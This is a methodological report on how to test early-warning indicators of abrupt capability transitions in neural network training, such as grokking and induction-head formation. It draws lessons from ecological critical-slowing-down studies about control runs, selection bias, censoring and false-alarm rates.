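# Control runs, blinding and false-alarm rates in testing early-warning indicators of AI capability transitions

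## What a test of an early-warning indicator has to show

A neural network learns in small steps that adjust its weights to reduce its error on the training data. This error falls smoothly over most of training, but some abilities appear abruptly, after a long period in which ordinary performance measurements show almost no sign of them. Researchers have therefore proposed early-warning indicators, which are quantities logged during training that should change before an ability appears. One motive is safety, since a dangerous behaviour could appear just as abruptly as a harmless one.

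In this report, a run is one training of one model, from initialisation to the end of its budget of steps. The transition is the first step at which the model meets a stated behavioural criterion. An alarm rule is the threshold that turns an indicator's value into a yes or a no. A positive run is one in which the transition occurs within the budget; in a control run, it does not.

### Two abrupt changes in small networks

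Most tests of such indicators use one of two changes that small networks show reliably. In grokking, a model memorises its training data and only much later generalises to examples outside it. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported the effect in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The task was to fill in the blanks of an arithmetic table, for instance division modulo 97, after training on half of the entries. The network had the training entries almost perfectly right in under 1,000 steps. On the remaining entries it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and it came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. (For this demonstration they had switched off weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, to show how late the change can come.)

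The wait before generalisation depends heavily on the set-up. On another task, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. On some tables, the network never generalised within the training budget. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even with 95% of the entries to train on. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also induced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules.

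Grokking is a good test bed because the usual curves don't show whether it is coming. As Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a model with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never do so. Xu dates the transition to the first step at which test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations in a row.

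The other change is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) while it processes the current one. An induction head copies patterns. If a text has already contained "Dr Okafor", the head raises the probability of "Okafor" when "Dr" appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the circuit as a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier, previous-token head copies into each position information about the token just before it. The induction head can then find a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copy the token at that position. A single-layer model has no earlier layer to supply this information, and induction heads never formed in the one they trained. In models with more layers, the heads appeared abruptly,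 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the reduction in loss from a longer context grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4.

The induction head needs the previous-token head, so the previous-token head should form first, and measurements support this. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided the training of a small two-layer language model into stages using a geometric measure that does not refer to attention heads. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found the same order in Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token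 score was already about ten times its baseline, while copying ability was close to zero. By the next checkpoint examined, copying ability had fully developed.

The point at which induction heads form is partly predictable before training starts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) fitted the number of updates before they form as e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where B is the batch size and C the context length. Model size made no significant difference. For a batch of 16 and contexts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives roughly 2,800 updates. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads did not form. Longer contexts made the heads form earlier in this study, which used natural text, but that may not hold in general. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025)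 found that in a minimal artificial task the waiting time grows with the square of the context length.

Any formula that predicts the transition step from the training recipe gives the same number for every run with that recipe. Howe trained 30 models that were identical except for the random seed, and their transitions occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An indicator read during the run would have to account for this remaining variation.

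### Critical slowing down

Much of the thinking about early warnings comes from ecology, where the abrupt change might be a lake turning turbid or a fishery collapsing. The central idea is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point because the forces that restore it weaken. In a simple model, the deviation from equilibrium at each time step is φ times the previous deviation plus a random shock. Disturbances die out quickly when φ is small, and φ approaches 1 as the system nears the tipping point. The correlation between successive measurements (the lag-1 autocorrelation) equals φ, so it rises. The variance also rises, because old shocks persist as new ones are added. It equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ², so it grows from 1.3 times the shock variance at φ = 0.5 to about 10 times at φ = 0.95.

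To turn this into an indicator, ecologists slide a window along the record, compute the autocorrelation or variance inside it at each position, and check whether the resulting series rises. They usually measure the rise with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of points in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is +1 for a series that always rises, −1 for one that always falls, and near 0 for one without a trend. The series 1, 3, 2, 4 has six pairs, five rising and one falling, so its tau is 4/6, or 0.67.

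In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) simulated a harvested resource. They raised the grazing pressure slowly over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at about step 970. Autocorrelation in the record before the collapse rose with a tau of 0.911, or 0.944 after they removed the slow trend. Both values are high, but they come from one simulated record that was certain to end in collapse, so they don't measure how often a record with no collapse ahead would score as high.

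Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collected exceptions to the theoretical link between slowing down and tipping points. Some systems collapse without slowing down first, and in one population model the variance falls as the collapse approaches. Other systems slow down and then change smoothly, without a tipping point. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, caution that even a sound signal indicates growing instability, not when the change will come.

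Standard early-warning methods assume a system resting near a stable equilibrium, small and simple noise, and an outside driver that changes slowly and in a consistent direction (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026, *From trends to optimized forecasts*). A network in training may not fit these assumptions, because its weights keep moving throughout and often no outside driver is changing. Some grokking studies still invoke critical slowing down. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) relates the steps left before grokking to the gap between an entropy measured in the network and a critical value, and describes the fitted curve as consistent with critical slowing down. The fit explains about half of the variance and includes only runs that grokked.

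### Counting alarms

In this invented example, an indicator and its alarm rule monitored 200 runs. All alarms in the top row came before the transition.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition occurs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No transition | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 78 | 122 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of monitored runs in which the transition occurs, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of these positive runs with an alarm before the transition, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of control runs with an alarm, here 60 of 180, or 33%. Precision is the share of alarms that the transition follows, here 18 of 78, or 23%.

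So more than three quarters of the alarms are false, even though the indicator catches nine transitions in ten. This happens because control runs outnumber positive runs nine to one, so a third of the control runs is more than nine tenths of the positive runs. Precision therefore depends on the mix of runs as much as on the indicator. If the 200 runs had been split evenly, the same two rates would have produced 90 correct alarms and about 33 false ones, a precision of 73%. If only 2 of the 200 had transitioned, precision would have fallen below 3%. Detection and false-alarm rates don't change with the mix in this way, because each is calculated within a single group.

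The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit counted. *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (2026) uses the same quantities but counts months, so its false-alarm rate is the fraction of quiet months with an alarm. For training, this report counts runs. If the rule checks the indicator 500 times in a control run and fires once, the whole run counts as a false alarm, even though the rate per check is only 0.2%.

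The table describes a single threshold. A stricter one would produce fewer false alarms and probably miss more transitions. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for all possible thresholds. The invented rule is one point on this curve, with a false-alarm rate of 33% and a detection rate of 90%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive run scores higher on the indicator than a randomly chosen control run. It is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

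Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the transition, and it is defined only for alarms that come before the transition. The table does not include lead time, so every figure above would be the same whether the 18 detections came five steps ahead or 5,000.

### Three claims, and what each one needs

People who call an indicator "predictive" may mean that it changes near transitions, that it distinguishes runs that will transition from runs that will not, or that it does so early enough for someone to act.

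Positive runs are enough to support the claim that an indicator changes near transitions. Xu's indicator, the commutator defect, is an example. It compares the weights after updates on two batches of data with the weights after the same updates in reverse order. A large difference means that the loss surface is strongly curved. On a task of tracking nested brackets, the defect rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked. On a task of translating commands into actions, it rose detectably beforehand in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. These results are solid evidence of an association in time, and they fill in the top row of the invented table.

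The claim that an indicator tells the two kinds of run apart depends on both rows. A researcher who had trained only the 20 positive runs would report 90% detection and could not discover the 60 false alarms, because false alarms occur only in runs that do not transition. The same gap between claims appears in Xu's earlier paper on arithmetic tasks, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026). The defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, but its size could be used only in retrospect to separate operations that grok from operations that do not. The paper raises the possibility that local measurements of curvature are not enough to predict grokking.

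A test also has to show how far ahead of the transition an indicator raises an alarm. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) notes that measures of discrimination do not show whether an alert precedes the event or how much warning it gives. Howe's 30 runs illustrate this. One rule raised an alarm when the previous-token score crossed a threshold. Another did so when the training loss fell below a level that Howe had picked with hindsight to favor that rule. The two rules ordered the runs from earliest to latest transition equally well; both had a rank correlation of 0.977. But the previous-token rule raised its alarm a median of 975 steps before the transition, about 15% of training, while the loss rule did so a median of 50 steps before. Howe calls the loss rule a nowcast because it detects the transition while it is under way.

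The amount of warning needed depends on who receives it. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning has no measurable skill unless it comes with a time horizon, and that its worth depends on what someone can do within that horizon and on what would be lost by responding needlessly. The warning must also be usable at the time. The entropy study reports an average advance warning of about 12,000 steps, measured from the first step at which the predicted time of grokking had an error below 20%. Nobody watching the run could have identified that step at the time, because computing the error requires the true time of grokking.

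A lead time is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because loosening the threshold can lengthen the lead. A rule that fires at the first step of every run detects every transition with the longest possible lead, but it is useless. Lead time can be measured only in runs where the transition occurs, while the false-alarm rate requires control runs where it does not. Howe trained 15 runs in which induction could not form alongside the 30 in which it did. The previous-token rule, which had a lead time of 975 steps, raised no alarm in any of the 15.

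## Why testing only on systems that changed inflates success

Ecologists can rarely make an ecosystem collapse on demand, so they have often tested their indicators on collapses that had already happened. The food web of the Baltic Sea, for example, reorganised abruptly in the late 1980s. In *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues (2012) tested which methods would have given warning of this shift, using records of two kinds of small crustacean. In one record, variability rose strongly two years before the shift, but autocorrelation, which should also have risen, fell. A method that searches for breaks in a record did best, giving two to four years' notice. But the researchers had no comparison sea that had stayed the same, so they could not tell how often these signals appear when no shift follows.

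Testing only on systems that changed leaves the bottom row of the 200-run table empty. Less obviously, choosing records because they end in a collapse also changes what the records look like.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, took the name of this problem from the courts. In People v. Collins, a California case of 1968, a mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person would fit the description of the culprit with a probability below 1 in 12 million. The lower courts found the defendant guilty, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision. The instructor's figure was the probability of the evidence given innocence, P(E|I). The court needed the probability of innocence given the evidence, P(I|E). Bayes' theorem connects the two:

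P(I|E) = P(E|I) × P(I) / P(E)

Almost everyone in a large city is innocent, so P(I) is close to 1. P(E), the probability that a random person fits the description, is tiny, and dividing one tiny number by another can give a large one. Suppose a description fits one innocent person in a million, in a city of five million. About five innocent people and the culprit fit it, so someone picked only for fitting the description has a 5/6 probability of being innocent.

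In the ecological version, the evidence is a sudden collapse. A "guilty" system is one whose conditions are slowly deteriorating towards a tipping point, the process that early-warning indicators are meant to detect. An "innocent" system has constant conditions and collapses by rare chance. If 1,000 stable lakes each have a 1% chance of collapsing during the period on record, and 10 deteriorating lakes all collapse, the archive of collapses will hold about 20 lakes. About half of them will be innocent, even though each stable lake was very unlikely to collapse. Boettiger (2012), in *prosecutors fallacy*, traces the idea to a suspicion that some of the historical climate shifts then used as test cases were chance events of this kind.

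### Collapses with no tipping point ahead

To see what innocent collapses look like, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population in which individuals are born and die at random. The average rates depend on the current population size n:

births = 500n² / (n² + 200²)

deaths = 0.5n + 180

Birth and death rates balance at about 504 individuals and again at about 250, which ecologists call an Allee threshold. Above 250, the population tends to return towards 504. At 300, for example, there are about 346 births and 330 deaths per unit of time. Below 250, the population tends to die out, and at 200 there are about 250 births and 280 deaths. Raising the death rate far enough would push this population over a tipping point, but Boettiger and Hastings held every parameter constant, so there was no approaching tipping point for an indicator to detect.

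Even so, 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. The paper gives the total as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger figure is more likely, because the paper also says that only 1% of simulations collapse this way, and 266 out of 20,000 is 1.3%. The follow-up study's code, in Boettiger (2013), *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations*, runs 20 batches of 1,000, so the smaller figure may be the size of one batch. The discrepancy affects the estimated collapse rate but not the comparison between the collapsed populations and the rest.

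For each of the 266 collapsed populations, Boettiger and Hastings took a stretch of the record that ended just before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold. They computed variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window half as long as the stretch and measured the trend in each with Kendall's tau. They did the same for a random sample of all the simulations. In the collapsed populations, tau was skewed towards positive values for both indicators, and many values were well above those from populations that had followed the same rules and survived. A second model, with a different equation and two non-zero stable states, showed the same bias. Boettiger and Hastings present the results as histograms and give no false-alarm rate at any stated cutoff, so the results establish the direction of the bias better than its size.

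An alternative method did not show the bias. It fits an equation for a system nearing a tipping point and estimates how fast the system is approaching it. For all 266 collapses, the estimated rate was indistinguishable from zero. Under this method, a rise in variance counts as a warning only if it is of a particular kind. Boettiger and Hastings warn that the method may still be open to the fallacy in other cases.

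### Why a chance collapse resembles a warning

A population that strays from 504 tends to return to it, and a slower decline leaves more time for recovery. The populations that reach the threshold are therefore mostly those that fell quickly, through a run of losses. During such a fall, each reading is close to the one before it and far from the usual level, so autocorrelation and variance both rise as the sliding window moves into the fall. Critical slowing down also raises both indicators, but it does so because the tendency to return to equilibrium weakens, which never happened in these simulations.

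The effect depends on how often the populations are sampled. In Boettiger's first attempt, *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, 129 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed, but their variance trends looked no different from those of the survivors because the collapses were too fast for the sampling rate to capture. With finer sampling, Boettiger (2012), in *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy*, found the bias, most strongly for variance. The data in that version ran to extinction and so included the final decline below the threshold, but the bias remained when the published version excluded that decline. Because the effect appeared only after the sampling rate changed, the simulation is best read as proof that selection can create a warning pattern. It does not establish how many published successes selection accounts for.

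Cutting each record earlier, before the fall begins, would remove the bias. But this requires knowing the stable level, which moves in a system that really is approaching a tipping point. An earlier cut would also discard part of any genuine signal.

### Drake's reply

Boettiger and Hastings had argued in the original paper that the rising indicators should not count as successes, even though these systems all collapsed, because a population partway through such a fall is still pulled back strongly and will probably recover. But by their account, the ecologist John Drake argued in a published comment that the bias could be used to forecast purely random transitions, which earlier researchers had considered impossible.

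Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, responded by instead selecting records that contained a large deviation, whether or not a collapse followed. In the population model, this meant a fall to 250, which is a weak test by itself because 250 is practically the threshold. The second model is a stronger test because it has only one stable state and so cannot undergo a transition. In it, random noise disturbs a quantity that is always pulled back towards zero, with a force proportional to its distance from zero. The selected records reached −4, about 3.6 standard deviations from the centre at the paper's settings. Before these deviations, too, tau was skewed towards positive values for both variance and autocorrelation. So the pattern shows that a large deviation is under way, whether or not the system can undergo a transition.

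Such a warning would also be short, because a warning that begins with the excursion can last no longer than the excursion does, however rare the event. In the mathematics of rare events, the waiting time for a deviation of size L under noise of strength σ grows as exp(L²/σ²), while the excursion itself lasts a time proportional to log(L/σ). When L rises from 3σ to 4σ, the wait becomes about 1,100 times longer, but the excursion becomes only about a quarter longer.

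Boettiger and Hastings accept a narrow form of Drake's suggestion, conceding that an excursion that is fast for the system may still be slow enough for a manager to respond. But the manager would want to know what share of such excursions end in collapse, and no one can estimate that share from collapses alone.

### Scores on systems that stayed the same

Early-warning indicators look less reliable when the test records include uneventful periods. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before every known market crash in its data, but also found seven strong rises that no crash followed. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals without having a critical transition.

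O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They collected long-term plankton records from nine lakes and sorted them into 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. They counted a transition as critical only if it appeared as a break both over time and in the response to environmental conditions, and if plankton density clustered around two levels. They checked how often each early-warning method classified a series correctly.

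Most methods did no better than chance. The best group of methods combined several plankton series and added new data as the record grew. Its estimated probability of a correct answer was 0.59 in monthly data and 0.71 in yearly data, but both 95% credible intervals included 0.5. The classic method, which slides a fixed window along a single series, had an estimated probability of 0.29 in yearly data.

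Some methods behave differently on the two kinds of series, which these averages don't show. O'Brien and colleagues ran two versions of EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions to recognise an approaching one. One version used raw values and the other used values rescaled to a common range. The table gives the estimated detection and false-alarm rates for both versions and for eigenMAF, which pools several series and had the best scores across all conditions.

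| Method | Data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| eigenMAF | Monthly | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| eigenMAF | Yearly | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Unscaled EWSNet would look excellent if tested only on the 44 transitioning series, but it also raised an alarm on most of the others. In a collection of 44 transitioning series and 242 others, 15% of the series transition, and at the monthly rates about 17% of the alarms would be correct. A lake manager would therefore learn almost nothing from an alarm. Rescaling the input made the model raise alarms rarely instead of nearly always, but did not make it much better at telling the two groups apart.

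The detection rates are probably inflated. O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways of removing trends and seasons from the data and, for each type of method, kept the one that gave the most correct predictions in the transitioning lakes. They did this deliberately, to give the methods a best case. But selecting on transitioning lakes alone favours whatever makes a method raise more alarms, because a method that always raised one would score perfectly. Some of EWSNet's false alarms may come from this choice.

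Two features of the data limit the comparison. The 286 series come from only nine lakes, so they amount to far fewer than 286 independent tests. The statistical model allowed for this, which is partly why the intervals are wide. Also, some of the 242 "non-transitioning" series come from plankton communities, such as the zooplankton of Lake Washington, that changed abruptly but did not meet the criteria for a critical transition. An alarm before such a change counts as false here, even though it might have been useful to a manager.

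The newest test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), analysed temperatures inside ten beehives in northern Italy. Five were infested with a parasitic mite, and beekeepers had treated the other five against it. The paper describes the infested group as the one that collapsed, but its methods section notes that one infested hive survived, so four hives collapsed and six survived.

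Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. With daily averages, the AUC was 0.32 for variance and 0.48 for autocorrelation. With readings every 20 minutes, it was 0.53 and 0.38. A plain fall in mean temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66.

Ten hives are too few to rank these indicators. If each hive contributes one score, a worthless indicator compared across two groups of five will have an AUC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and every value above is within one standard deviation of 0.5. The data can't show that mean temperature is better than variance, or that either has any value, though a near-perfect indicator would probably have scored higher. The infested and treated hives were also in separate apiaries 4 km apart, so a difference between the groups could come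 from the mites or the site as easily as from an approaching collapse.

The alarm dates show the problem more clearly than the AUCs. Proverbio and colleagues chose the threshold for mean temperature that best balanced detections against false alarms, and counted an alarm when the trend stayed beyond it for five consecutive days. With daily data, the rule raised an alarm in two of the four hives that collapsed and in all six that survived. With 20-minute data, it raised one in all ten, and the median alarm came only about three days earlier in the hives that collapsed. Every hive cools as winter approaches. A study of only the four hives that collapsed could have reported that falling temperature gave weeks of warning in all of them.

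### Two errors in tests on training runs

Tests on neural networks can go wrong in both of the ways the ecologists found, and it helps to distinguish the two because they need different fixes.

Without control runs, the false-alarm rate is unknown, however many positive runs there are. On the bracket task, Xu's commutator defect rose before grokking in 15 of 15 runs. The same result in 1,500 of 1,500 runs would make the detection rate more certain, but the false-alarm rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

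The other error is to end each positive run's record at the transition and then look for a rise in what remains. Adding control runs does not fix this. Boettiger and Hastings compared the collapsed populations with a random sample of all their simulations, and the collapsed populations still scored higher. Their records ended at the collapse, which the analyst could locate only by knowing the outcome, while the endpoints of the comparison records did not depend on the outcome. (In the code for the follow-up, the comparison records are the first 501 readings of each simulation.) An AUC computed from the two groups would have been above 0.5, and an analyst might have mistaken that for skill at detecting an approaching tipping point, though none of the simulations was approaching one.

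Training runs can show a rise before the marked transition point even without a chance excursion, because abrupt transitions still take time. The climb in test accuracy took up most of the million-step grokking run that Power and colleagues used as a demonstration. If the transition is defined as the step at which test accuracy reaches 98%, a record that ends just before that step consists largely of this climb. Anything that changes as the network generalises will show a trend in that record. Test accuracy itself would have a high Kendall's tau, although its rise is part of the transition rather than an early warning of it.

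Someone monitoring a run can't cut the record at the transition, since they don't know where it is or whether there will be one. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* draws the same contrast for wildlife, between researchers who score simulations and laboratory populations after the fact and a manager who watches species whose fate is unknown. The remedy is to compute the indicator forwards from the first step of every run, using only the readings available at each point, and to note when the alarm rule first fires. Proverbio and colleagues computed their indicators this way. O'Brien and colleagues only partly solved the problem. They ended the records of lakes with a transition before the year of the shift and those of lakes without one at 85% of their length, so the outcome still determined where the first group's records ended.

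A test can have either error without the other. Applying a fixed threshold forwards in time, but only to runs that grok, gives valid detection rates and lead times but doesn't measure false alarms. If a test includes plenty of control runs but cuts the positive runs at the transition, it gives a false-alarm rate, but its detection rate is one that no one monitoring a live run could achieve.

### Where the comparison with ecology is weak

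Experiments on whole lakes are hard to repeat. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes one in which ecologists added predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake as a reference, giving one positive case and one control. Boettiger (2013), in *Tipping Points Comment In Nature*, notes that indicators used in the field lack the replicates and controls of an experiment, and proposes measuring baselines or simulating the missing comparison group with a statistical model. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated error rates for common indicators in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* and found that they could be severe even under favourable assumptions.

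Researchers can avoid this problem with small networks by training the same model again with another random seed, or by changing the recipe so that the ability cannot form. Howe did both, with 30 runs of one kind and 15 of the other. Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid the prosecutor's fallacy because they produce a complete set of outcomes. For training runs, this holds only if every run stays in the analysis. Someone who trains 40 networks, finds that 27 grok and studies only those 27 has again selected only systems that changed. Studies of published checkpoints have a similar bias if researchers pick the models because an ability is known to have appeared in them.

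The mechanism may differ too. The simulated populations stayed at a stable level under constant conditions until chance pushed them away from it. When such escapes are rare, waiting times vary widely. If the average wait were 6,500 steps, 30 runs would typically include one that escaped within a few hundred steps and another that took more than 20,000. Howe's 30 runs all formed induction heads between steps 5,650 and 7,400. This narrow range suggests steady progress towards the transition, so selecting runs for a lucky excursion is probably a smaller concern in that setting than the rise that comes from including the transition itself. Chance may matter more for a recipe under which some seeds grok within the budget and others do not. Analysing only the seeds that grokked would then be closer to what Boettiger and Hastings simulated.

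## Choosing and building the control runs

The choice of control runs strongly affects a test's result, because a control run only shows whether the indicator raises a false alarm under that run's conditions. A run in which the network learns almost nothing is an easy test for an indicator to pass.

### The same recipe with other seeds

The closest match for a run that undergoes the transition is a run with the same settings but a different random seed that doesn't undergo it. Because the settings are identical, a difference in settings can't be what allows an indicator to distinguish runs with the transition from runs without it.

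Some recipes do produce both outcomes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained between 80 and 250 networks per configuration and found that at some sizes the scores formed two clusters, failures and successes. Researchers can also search for such a recipe. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of a small pretrained language model with 80 different seeds, then continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. Most of the 80 models never learned to answer in the required format when exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, while all of them learned to above 20%. At 10% the models divided into two groups, so that mixture would supply both positive runs and controls.

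A few controls of this kind are already available among public models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size. One task was to complete the second copy of a repeated string. At the smaller sizes, some seeds had not learned to do this by the end of training, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten had. Same-recipe controls for a given task can therefore run out as models grow, and a researcher who wants them at a larger size needs a harder task.

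Baherwani and colleagues used a model's final checkpoint to decide whether it had the ability. That was safe for their tasks, where they checked that models did not lose the ability again, but it isn't safe in general. Howe found that the induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. Researchers who tested only the final checkpoint could classify such a run as a control, and would then count a correct alarm as a false one. To avoid this, they have to apply the behavioural criterion at every evaluation.

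### Runs that ended too early

A run without a transition may be censored, meaning that it ended too early to reach one. An alarm in a censored run could correctly forecast a transition that would have come with more steps. The absence of an alarm is also ambiguous, because the indicator might have gone on to fire before the transition or to miss it.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) shows how much a run's stopping point can affect the false-alarm count. The study followed models through fine-tuning, a short further training that could make them broadly misaligned, and used a monitor to predict when misaligned behaviour would exceed 6%. At five checkpoints, the monitor predicted misaligned behaviour above 6% before it had occurred. All five checkpoints came from runs that later crossed that threshold. If training had stopped at those checkpoints,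 the predictions would have looked like false alarms.

Censoring is a particular risk in grokking studies because grokking can take so long. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested an indicator on small transformers learning modular addition. The indicator fits a simple linear model to the recent course of the network's confidence in the right answers, and a poor fit (a high residual) counts as a warning. They trained for at most 6,000 steps, and the indicator raised an alarm in 6 of the 12 runs that had not grokked by then. But they note that without weight decay, some seeds generalise only after step 500,000, so at least some runs of this kind are censored.

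Counting those alarms as correct would be too generous, because a warning at step 5,000 of a change at step 500,000 is of little use. Testers can avoid this by fixing a horizon before the test, say 5,000 steps, and counting an alarm as correct only if the transition follows within it. Each control then has to train for 5,000 steps beyond the last point at which an alarm counts. If no transition has occurred by the end, every alarm in that run was false under this rule, even if a transition might have occurred later.

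Without a horizon, a generous training budget reduces the problem but can't remove it. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu trained 12 controls without weight decay on operations that normally grok. One of them grokked at step 41,700. The runs with weight decay had taken about 3,000 steps to grok, so even with a budget of 40,000 steps, more than ten times the usual wait, this run would have passed as a control.

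Howe (2026) had the same difficulty in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, where 8 of a set of 30 grokking runs had not generalised after 50,000 epochs. The paper describes the stalled runs as "not dead" and plots survival curves, which show the share of runs that had not yet generalised at each epoch. These curves count a censored run as not having generalised by the time it stopped, without assuming what would have happened next.

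### Runs stuck in a wrong solution

A network can also finish learning with the wrong rule. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. To turn "the dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, giving "will the dog that can swim bark?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which is "can". Both rules fitted the training questions but gave different answers on a separate test set. The six-layer networks were trained from 80 seeds on a mixture that mostly favoured the English rule. After 600,000 steps, most scored 100% on this test and some scored 0%.

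A network at 0% is applying the crude rule consistently. It already answers its training questions correctly, so training puts less pressure on it to change than on a network that still makes errors. Its loss has also fallen and it has built some internal machinery, which is much of what happens in a positive run. An indicator that fires as often in these runs as in the positive ones is detecting that a network has learned a rule, not that it is about to learn the rule of interest.

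Stuck runs can be very hard controls. Howe's main study began with 466 grokking runs. One collection of arithmetic runs included controls that had formed the full internal structure but still did not generalise. No indicator Howe tried could keep its false-alarm rate at 5% on that collection, because the controls showed more signs of progress than the positive runs did before their transitions.

Nothing guarantees that a stuck run stays stuck, so the horizon rule applies here as well.

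### Blocking the ability

If nearly every seed transitions, the researcher has to build controls in which the ability can't form. Howe did this in two ways, by removing the training signal the ability needs and by removing part of the architecture.

The networks learned an artificial language in which the current token largely determines the next one and stretches of text recur later in the same context. Predicting a recurring stretch requires induction. In the first version of the language, however, a network could copy from a fixed distance back without an induction head. Howe found this shortcut in trial runs and removed it by varying the distance. The transition was the first point at which a network predicted repeated text at least 2 nats better at two evaluations in a row.

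Howe's 45 transformers were the 30 two-layer positive runs already described and 15 controls. Ten of the controls had the same architecture and the same language but no repetition in the data, so nothing rewarded induction. The other five trained on the language but had only one layer. The indicator was the first layer's previous-token score, with an alarm threshold of 0.10. The score crossed the threshold before the transition in all 30 positive runs, but never in a control. In the ten controls without repetition, the highest scores ranged from 0.036 to 0.061.

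*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) supports the one-layer block by proving that a one-layer transformer cannot solve the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can. Censoring is not a concern for small one-layer networks, because more training steps would not enable them to solve the task.

The two blocks have opposite weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. Runs without repetition have the same architecture as the positive runs but different data, while one-layer runs have a different architecture but can use the same data. An indicator that merely reacts to the change in data might separate the positive runs from the runs without repetition, but it would not separate them from one-layer runs trained on the same data.

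Some methods of blocking a capability lack the certainty of the one-layer proof. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) added a training objective that pushed networks towards features of the wrong kind for modular arithmetic. It stopped generalisation in 14 of 15 runs. A researcher who labelled runs by their setup would have wrongly counted the fifteenth as a control. That run should be grouped with the positive runs of the same recipe or excluded from the test. Finding such runs requires measuring the behaviour in blocked runs as carefully as in the others.

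### Why easy controls flatter an indicator

Howe had preregistered the prediction that previous-token heads would form in the ten runs without repetition and set off false alarms. Neither happened, because in that language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so a network gains nothing by looking at the token before it. The one-layer runs were also easy controls, because they had no second layer to use the previous-token information.

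The fifteen quiet runs showed that the indicator stays low when nothing pushes it up, but not how it behaves when previous-token heads are useful for some other purpose. Such uses are likely in natural text. For example, "New York" and "old York" tend to have different continuations, and a network needs information from the previous token to tell them apart.

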